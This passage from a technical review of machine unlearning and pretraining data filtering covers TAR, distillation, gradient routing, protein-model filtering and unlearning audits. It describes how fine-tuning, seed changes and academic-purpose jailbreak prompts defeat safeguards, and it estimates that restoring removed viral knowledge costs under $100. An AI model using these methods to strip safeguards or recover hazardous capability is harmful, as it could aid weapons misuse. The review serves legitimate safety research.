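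Kodama and colleagues tested whether the unlearning might be so shallow that any small random change to the weights undoes it, or whether retraining might move the weights back the way they came. For the weights that connect a neuron to a clause's inputs, they calculated how much of the change made by retraining lay along the line from the unlearned network back to the original. The averages ranged from 91% to 100%, depending on the clauses and the retraining data, and were at least 96% when that data contained only other clauses. For a random change to four weights, the average would be about 42%.

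The design may account for part of this apparently strong evidence that retraining retraces the path of unlearning. The four inputs of a clause play the same role, so almost any training tends to raise or lower their weights together. Unlearning and retraining could therefore move the weights along the same line without one specifically reversing the other. The calculation also doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement along that line. The return of the clause is better evidence, because it shows that the weights moved far enough in the right direction for it to work again.

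Distillation was the exception, producing fresh networks whose encodings were at almost exactly right angles to the originals. Retraining these networks on other clauses never restored the forgotten clause. Surprisingly, neither did retraining on the complete original data, which included examples of that clause. Only data consisting entirely of that clause restored it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new network's neurons had become organized around the permitted clauses, which made it hard to add another.

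Distillation therefore removed the circuit, but it required building a new network, which for a language model is closer to training a replacement than to repairing the old weights. The result also fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that lasting unlearning moves the weights a long way. CIR seems to conflict with that finding, since it works best when it disturbs the model as little as possible. Both findings can hold if lasting removal depends on changing the particular weights that hold the fact. A developer who doesn't know which weights those are has to disturb all of them, while CIR may get a similar result with smaller changes by better estimating which weights to change.

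### Training against the attacker

A developer could also skip the diagnosis and train the model to withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They start with a model that has already unlearned the hazardous material in a way similar to RMU. Each of the 750 rounds that follow goes like this:

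1. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
2. Measure how confidently the attacked copy predicts hazardous text.
3. Adjust the weights of the model itself so that its attacked copies will be less confident, while keeping its behaviour on harmless text the same.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average over attacks of L(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × (retain loss of θ)

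where L is low when the attacked copy is unsure of its predictions, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would take too much computation. TAR instead calculates the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applies it to the original ones.

The result depended heavily on the choice of L. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions wrong, it learned to produce enormous errors during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack succeeded as usual. Rewarding uncertainty in those predictions instead eventually blocked the simulated attacks throughout.

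They then attacked a version of Llama 3 in up to 26 ways, using 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. The table gives average accuracy on WMDP, except in the last column, which covers the MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazardous one.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
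| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

These were the first results to suggest that an open-weight language model could resist hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But the loss of general knowledge is large, at 10.6 points on average. An average over 26 attacks is also the wrong measure of security, because an attacker can try all 26 and keep the best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker against some learning rates and against attacks that train only a small set of added parameters, but they expected that developers could fix such gaps by training against more kinds of attack.

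In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) later retested the biology model that the TAR team had released. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, and this was sometimes enough to break the safeguard. Changing the seed also broke RepNoise, the earlier method that adds noise to harmful representations. Small changes to the learning-rate schedule, the fine-tuning software or the wording of the test prompt could also change the results drastically.

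This suggests that TAR trained the model to resist the attacks used in training, and perhaps only their particular settings, without removing much of the knowledge. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim only what they have tested. They give the example of household safes, some of which are rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model could be useful, but it would have to state the tools and the time.

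Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, found that TAR also did poorly on general questions. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps, tested them every 100 steps, and multiplied each model's error rate on WMDP biology by its accuracy on general questions. A high score therefore required getting the hazardous questions wrong and the general ones right. TAR scored lowest. Its error rate on the hazardous questions was excellent, averaging about 92%, but its accuracy on the general ones averaged only 14%.

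Both figures are worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The test was small, with 100 questions per benchmark, but the effect is too large to be a sampling accident. A developer might not mind if an attacker ends up with a broken model, but people also fine-tune open models for honest purposes. If their fine-tuning has the same effect, the safeguard leaves much less reason to publish the weights.

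TAR didn't help in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers either. Adding it to several unlearning methods made none of them more resistant, while rewarding distance from the original weights usually helped. The comparison favours methods based on an explanation of why knowledge returns over one that trains against a sample of attacks, though TAR was built for language models and may suit classifiers badly.

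None of these methods offers much protection against an attacker who doesn't retrain the model. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded jailbreaks from their threat model. Xiao and colleagues leave to future work both jailbreaks and the risk that storing the weights at lower precision might revive forgotten knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that this gap makes resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete standard for open-weight models. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can rewrite the prompt or edit the activations, and both take much less computation than training.

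## The case for models that never learned the material

Unlearning aims to remove material from weights that already encode it. Some researchers think this is the wrong place to start, because developers can rely on knowledge being absent only if it never entered the weights or if they train new weights without it. Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers offer some support for this view, since fine-tuning restored knowledge of the forgotten photographs in several unlearned networks but not in the one never trained on them.

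The developer of the virology model would do most of the work before or during training. They could leave dangerous virology out of the training data, train a new model to imitate an unlearned one, or confine the virology to a small set of weights and delete those weights before release.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when every user goes through an interface the developer monitors, which rules it out for open-weight models.

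Their filter has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of key terms that a language model picked out from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then check the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

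The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and drops everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The weak version does the same in that phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where the data contain more specialised text. There it dropped 5% of documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong version. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to err on the side of removing too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 98% of the hazardous biology is caught this way, only 44% of the flagged documents are hazardous.

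O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so they used two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models all guessed correctly from the answer options alone, which leaves 868. The other shows the model each answer separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

On the version without listed options, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though applying circuit breakers to the unfiltered model lowered its score slightly more. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense, including MMLU without its biology subjects. Judged by these scores alone, filtering is about as good as the best suppression method, but it resists attacks better.

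Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their best classifier, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 on synthetic test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. When the larger model rechecked what the smaller one had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the hazardous score. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

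Filtering with the smaller classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% in a model whose size the paper describes only as medium. The paper calls this a 33% reduction because it removes 2.9 of the 8.7 points above guessing. Some of the remaining two-thirds may come from test-taking tricks, like picking the longest answer, and some from hazardous text the classifier missed. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The paper leaves retraining and prompting attacks to future work.

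### Retraining and prompting a filtered model

The best evidence that filtering leaves no hidden knowledge comes from retraining on harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, circuit breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge didn't change. If the filtered models had contained suppressed knowledge, this fine-tuning could well have revealed it.

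The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology forget set for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and that many of those safeguards fail within a few dozen steps. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

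That goes too far, because a filtered model has the same basis for learning virology as any other model that is good at general biology. The number of steps also makes the attack sound harder than it is. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result as showing that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance. They estimate that such a run takes about 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor and costs about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the model's training data.

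An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model blocked this and made the model more resistant to attacks on its activations. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The harm may be limited when the text is easy to find, since anyone who can find the right paper can also read it without the model.

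The team also trained models on false biology, expecting this to strengthen the filter, but it often raised scores on hazardous knowledge instead. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. This suggests that even the stricter tests don't measure knowledge perfectly.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to either discard a whole article because of one dangerous paragraph or keep the paragraph along with the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They used two methods, neither of which trains the model to predict the medical tokens. Loss masking leaves these tokens in the input, while removal replaces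 them with a placeholder.

Filtering worked better as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after a 7,000th of the training computation, compared with about a 30th for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects.

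Retraining on medical papers restored performance in every case. At the largest size, undoing removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The advantage for document filtering is far smaller than O'Brien and colleagues found, though the two studies aren't directly comparable. Rathi and Radford measured how well the models predicted medical text, not how many questions they answered, and their document filter probably let more medical passages through.

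Linear probes distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, even though the filtered models largely lacked the medical knowledge. This is the reverse of what LEACE does. A probe's success at detecting a topic is therefore not evidence that the model knows much about it.

The readable label also helps with refusal training. After training to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as it refused health questions.

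### A student that copies only the outputs

Once a developer has trained a model, filtering helps only if they start again. Distillation lets them reuse some of the old model as the "teacher" of a new "student". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment that separates what a model does from what its weights encode.

Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, with Korean as the forget set, and a second model, the "oracle", on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its next-token probabilities almost exactly matched the oracle's on both languages, and did the same with a model that started from random weights. All three models now behaved alike. But when the researchers trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, while the model that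 had started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's pace. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

So an unlearning method could make a model behave exactly as if it had never seen the forget set and still leave the knowledge in place, depending on the model's starting weights.

In practice, a developer has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The student starts with random weights and learns only from the teacher's next-token probabilities on ordinary, unlabelled training text. If the teacher's predictions on Korean are uninformative, the student learns to make uninformative predictions too. Any knowledge of Korean left in the teacher's weights can reach the student only through those predictions, so knowledge that never affects them is not transferred.

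The students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But the teachers' flaws carried over to the students. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. A teacher unlearned with MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on the forget set, got 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's student.

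### Trading computation for robustness

Training a student from scratch can cost nearly as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student partway between the old weights and random ones:

1. Unlearn the material with an ordinary method, to get a teacher with weights θ.
2. Make a damaged copy of the teacher, with weights (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N.
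3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the teacher until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the training data once.

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how far the student moves from the old weights, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the student keeps the old weights, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, so the student kept 40% of each old weight and received noise at 6% of its normal strength.

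More damage made the model more resistant but took more computation to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering requires labels for all of it. The strength of the noise mattered much less than α. This suggests that most of the resistance comes from the damage, which fits Siddiqui and colleagues' results.

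The results on WMDP are weaker. The team used MaxEnt or RMU to unlearn the biology and cybersecurity material from Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. Under seven kinds of attack, the model regained the ability to answer questions on that material more slowly than with unlearning alone. But UNDO lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods balanced resistance and general knowledge about as well. The team had no filtered version of Gemma 2 for comparison.

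Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train the model. A company with the full training set could do much more. But these settings only shrink every weight by a quarter, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The argument that hidden knowledge can't pass to the student assumes that the student starts with fresh weights, so it hardly applies here. The WMDP experiment tests an approximation of the idea that takes less compute, and the stronger results on Korean and arithmetic come from models at most a twentieth of the size.

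Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the hazardous material in the large model first would add little to their costs.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the hazardous text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that tolerates more mistakes. Normally, each training passage can change any weight in the model, but gradient routing makes passages labelled hazardous mostly affect a chosen group of neurons. The model still learns the hazardous material, but mostly in those neurons, which the developer deletes after training and before releasing the model.

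The method can also work on unlabelled hazardous text. Once the chosen neurons have learned from labelled passages to predict dangerous virology, they help predict the unlabelled passages too. This reduces the error on those passages, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the same material. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

The first test of gradient routing used a small model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the forget set. When some of those stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more knowledge of the forget set than data filtering, but it damaged the model's performance on other stories. When all of them were labelled, data filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

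They also trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the model's predictions on all text, so they repaired it with 32 steps of ordinary training. They then retrained it on two passages from the WMDP biology forget set. Its loss on other passages from that set was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with an increase of 0.032 on ordinary web text. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the deletion had affected more than the model's ability to predict those words. But retraining on two passages is a very weak attempt to recover the knowledge.

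Shilov and colleagues' refinement, selective gradient masking (SGTM), is stricter. It reserves one of the 32 attention heads (the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens) and a few dozen neurons in each layer. Text labelled hazardous can change only their weights. For text labelled harmless, the method switches these weights off, so the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains all the weights as usual.

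In one experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish text. The amount of Spanish that remained by this measure shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

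A second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues then retrained the model until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered one did:

| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
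| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was as hard to undo as the stricter filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It reduced general performance by as much as cutting the training computation by 5–6% would. The models were tiny by current standards, and the scores measure how well the models predict text, so the results are weak evidence about whether a larger model could answer dangerous questions.

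*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small removable module to each layer for each sensitive subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, the programming language Lisp.

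The results are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. With all the data labelled, GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering at every model size, and with both methods larger models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects. With only half the data labelled, GRAM's average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering, because filtering left all the unlabelled virology in the training data.

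In a smaller test with children's stories, brief retraining on the removed topics raised the ratio from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. For MaxEnt, it rose from 0.84 to 0.98, an almost complete recovery. Even in the larger experiments, the attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the performance, as with filtered models.

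GRAM's clear advantage for the virology developer is that a single training run produces both a public model without the virology module and a model that includes it for vetted virologists. But the developer still has to decide where ordinary virology ends and dangerous virology begins, and Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap too much.

### The protein study

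The most serious evidence against relying on leaving material out of training comes from models that read proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters in these strings, and so learns patterns that help predict a protein's shape or how a mutation will affect it. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and data filtering has been their preferred safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

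Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published the study in October 2026. They trained models with the same design as ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the data and others on data with viral proteins filtered out. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). The filters could be unusually clean because the database already records which organism each protein comes from.

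Filtering made all the models worse at filling in hidden letters in viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but only by 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231).

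However, most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models performed best on this family. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. Filtering can only prevent a model from learning what it otherwise would have, and these models may not have learned much about influenza even without filtering.

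The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld, and tested them on other viral proteins. They counted performance as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table lists the computation required, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), and its cost at the study's rate of $4 an hour for a high-end graphics processor.

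| Parameters | To restore filling in letters | Approximate cost | To restore predicting mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $15 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 |

The fine-tuning used at most about 0.4% as many tokens as the original training. The recovered models became slightly worse on other proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones. After further fine-tuning on laboratory measurements, the recovered 3-billion-parameter model performed almost the same as the unfiltered one on both viral and non-viral proteins, so the recovery wasn't limited to the original tests.

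Another result complicates the use of retraining as a test for hidden knowledge. The team fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. The model had never seen a viral protein or a close relative of one, yet its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. Retraining without the excluded material can therefore recover some performance even when nothing was hidden, at least for a skill that carries over from one kind of protein to another. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, an advantage that seemed to come only from viral data.

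Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single design, and stopped after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. The tests measure how well a model predicts features of viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how that relates to the ability to design a dangerous virus. The costs also leave out finding and preparing the viral sequences, but most of those sequences are in public databases.

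### Would text models be as cheap to restore?

The cost of recovery rose steeply with the size of the protein models, so it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. But if Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of about $50 for the 6.9-billion-parameter language model is right, recovery has so far cost similar amounts for text and protein models. The attacks in the two studies are similar in cost, although O'Brien and colleagues describe their result as resistance to 10,000 steps and Maiwald and colleagues describe theirs as a failure to resist $80 of computing.

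There are still good reasons to expect text models to differ from protein models. Related proteins share long stretches of sequence, so training on some members of a family helps with the others. Facts in text are often independent of one another, so an attacker who wants a particular fact has to find a text that contains it. Learning how one virus spreads, for example, doesn't reveal the result of an unpublished experiment on another. Viral protein sequences are also sorted and free to download, whereas useful texts on weapons may be scattered, secret or wrong. For their attack, O'Brien and colleagues could use the collection of hazardous papers they had already used to build the filter, but a real attacker might have to assemble one.

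Text models are easier to exploit for other reasons too. They can use a document in the prompt, which ESM-2 wasn't designed to do, though some newer protein models can look up related sequences. Barez and colleagues worry that a model could rebuild deleted knowledge from harmless science, and the same concern applies to filtered text models. Text filters also miss more dangerous material, because no database labels every dangerous paragraph.

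Biological models may also infer material left out of their training data. Scale AI and its academic partners found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered models like Evo 2, where common techniques can recover it. If the filter did remove the dangerous sequences, the model must have learned the relevant patterns from permitted ones, so filtering the data did not fully keep out the knowledge.

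A filtered model still differs from an unlearned one. Deeb and Roger showed that retraining an unlearned model on some facts can bring back others that the attacker never supplied. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge of this kind to recover, so an attacker has to train it on the material itself. But a model that is good at biology can learn that material quickly, and filtering can't prevent this. Filtering therefore protects only to the extent that the training is expensive, and for someone who already has the right texts, it may cost less than $100.

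## What counts as removal: three standards compared

People can agree that a filtered model was never trained on the dangerous virology, and that an attacker could train it on that material with little effort, yet disagree about whether the developer has removed the virology. Filtering meets the standard that nothing in the weights comes from the dangerous texts, but not the standard that an attacker can't get dangerous help from the model.

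Linear guardedness, which LEACE provides, requires that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the model's activations better than a constant guess would. Retrain equivalence requires an unlearned model to match one trained from scratch without the forget set. Elicitation resistance requires that someone with a stated level of effort and access cannot bring the knowledge back into use.

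| | Linear guardedness | Retrain equivalence | Elicitation resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of inspection | Activations, at the layers where an eraser runs | The whole model, compared with models that never had the forget set | The model's behaviour when someone tries to recover the knowledge |
| Against whom | Anyone who fits a linear probe | An observer trying to tell unlearned models from retrained ones | An attacker with stated access, data and computing power |
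| Possible proof | Exact, for the sample used to fit the eraser | A proof about the procedure, for exact retraining and a few certified methods | None so far for large models, though one successful attack refutes a claim |
| Left open | Nonlinear probes and everything in the weights | How easily the model could learn or infer the material anyway | Stronger attackers, and attacks nobody has tried |

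### Retrain equivalence as a distance between distributions

The formal definition compares the distribution of models that training followed by unlearning could produce with the distribution that training without the forget set could produce. It compares distributions rather than the weights of individual models because the initial weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so two training runs on the same data produce different weights.

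Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are the same. The approximate version, which Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, take from earlier work, allows a small difference. For every set S of possible models,

Pr(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. S could be, for example, all the models that reveal a certain person's address. The number ε limits how much likelier such a model can be after unlearning than after retraining, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the distributions are identical.

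Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a given model was unlearned or retrained, and δ is zero. With an ε of 0.1, no test of the model can make her more than 52.5% sure that it was unlearned. With an ε of 5, she could become 99.3% sure, so a guarantee at that level is very weak.

### Exact and certified methods

The simplest exact method is to retrain the whole model without the deleted data. SISA, which needs less compute, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each, and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the network that used it. Splitting the data usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because each network learns from less of it.

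Certified methods change the existing weights and come with a proof that ε and δ are below stated values. They typically add random noise to hide any remaining influence of the forget set. Most of the proofs assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, though a few recent proofs don't need that assumption. RMU, gradient ascent and the other methods people use on language models have no such proof.

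Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that can refute a claimed ε. They divide the candidate forget set into batches, add a random half of the batches to the training data, train a model, and then apply the unlearning method to remove those batches. They then use the unlearned model to guess which batches were in the training data. If the unlearning worked, they should do little better than chance. The number of correct guesses over many runs gives a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence.

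On a small image classifier with a randomly chosen forget set, ε was at least 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set and at least 79.5 for gradient ascent. The worst result, 142.5, came from applying a method certified for convex losses to a network whose loss is not convex. Two certified methods whose assumptions held produced very small bounds.

But a small bound doesn't confirm a certificate. For one of these two methods, the bound stayed near zero even with the target ε set to 100,000, a value at which the certificate guarantees nothing. Either the method removes data far more thoroughly than its proof guarantees, or the audit fails to detect much of what remains.

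### Forget quality

An audit like this needs dozens of training runs, which is too expensive for a large language model. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore designed a test that needs only one retrained model. They had a model unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors, then compared it with the retrained model, which had learned only about the others.

Each author has 20 questions. For each question about a forgotten author, the test calculates

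truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer)

after adjusting the probabilities for the length of the answers. It uses a paraphrase of the right answer, because fine-tuning makes the exact wording in the training data unusually probable. One question asks in what genre Carmen Montenegro writes. If a model gives 0.5 to historical fiction, the right answer, and an average of 0.1 to wrong ones such as romance, the truth ratio is 0.2. A model that has never read about her might give 0.2 and 0.18, for a ratio of 0.9.

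Forget quality measures how similar the unlearned model's truth ratios are to the reference model's. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of questions at or below each value of the ratio for the two models and finds the largest difference between these shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test found no evidence of a difference between the models. For a Llama-2 model that had unlearned nothing, forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁹.

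None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05 when forgetting two authors. Some scored well when there were more authors to forget, but those models had become unusable. Newer methods do much better. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, measured a forget quality of 0.999 for SimNPO on a small Llama 3.2 model, without a collapse in the model's other abilities.

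Because the statistic is a p-value, it depends on the number of questions as well as on how similar the models are. With two forgotten authors, there are only 40 questions, and the shares can differ by about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, they can differ by about 10 points. A high score on the smallest forget set is therefore weak evidence that the models match.

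The test also compares only one property of the two models. Gupta and colleagues studied four methods with forget qualities between 0.765 and 0.999 on those 40 questions. They had another language model write prompts to extract the answers, for instance by claiming an academic purpose. An automated judge counted 73% to 84% of the responses as leaks, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

Those percentages are probably too high. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and found that the judge had counted two false answers as leaks and missed one real leak. The team also didn't attack a reference model, so some of the leaks may be good guesses. Kuwait City, for example, is an easy guess for the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. But another unlearned model, with a forget quality of 0.919, repeated the training answer about his winning the Prix Goncourt word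 for word. A model never trained on text about him would almost certainly not have done that, so this one fell short of retrain equivalence despite its high score.

### The same weights from different data

Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor who has only the weights can't establish that a developer unlearned a record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step moves the weights according to the average gradient of a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could take the log of a training run and replace every batch that contains the record with one that doesn't but would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. The new log would describe a plausible training run that never used the record, even though the developer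 hadn't changed the model.

Thudi and colleagues tried this "forging" on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update was closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000 digits, the weights after a forged step were about 0.000001 away from the real ones. Large batches are easier to forge because averages over many examples vary less.

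Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure that a developer runs. They reject any definition on which a model has unlearned a record if its weights are close to some that retraining could have produced, since a developer could meet that definition by doing nothing. Their objection is weaker against the definition based on distributions, which already describes a procedure. But nobody can work out the distribution from a single model, because different procedures can produce the same model. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give real guarantees, provided that someone checks that the developer ran them.

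Later work suggests that forging would be hard to do undetected. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that, under some conditions on the model, the volume of data points that reproduce a given gradient to within a tolerance τ shrinks at least as fast as τ^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10 billion. They argue that a forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor could detect. They also cite findings that rounding errors make exact forgery unrealistic and that forged steps usually deviate by more than ordinary computing noise.

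These results help only an auditor who can see the training log and the data. The forged batches of digits consisted of ordinary examples, so she could detect the forgery only by noticing that the selection was odd. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that lets the developer show, without revealing the data, that they ran the unlearning procedure correctly. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) replaces the retrained model with a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test on the model's outputs.

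### The order of training

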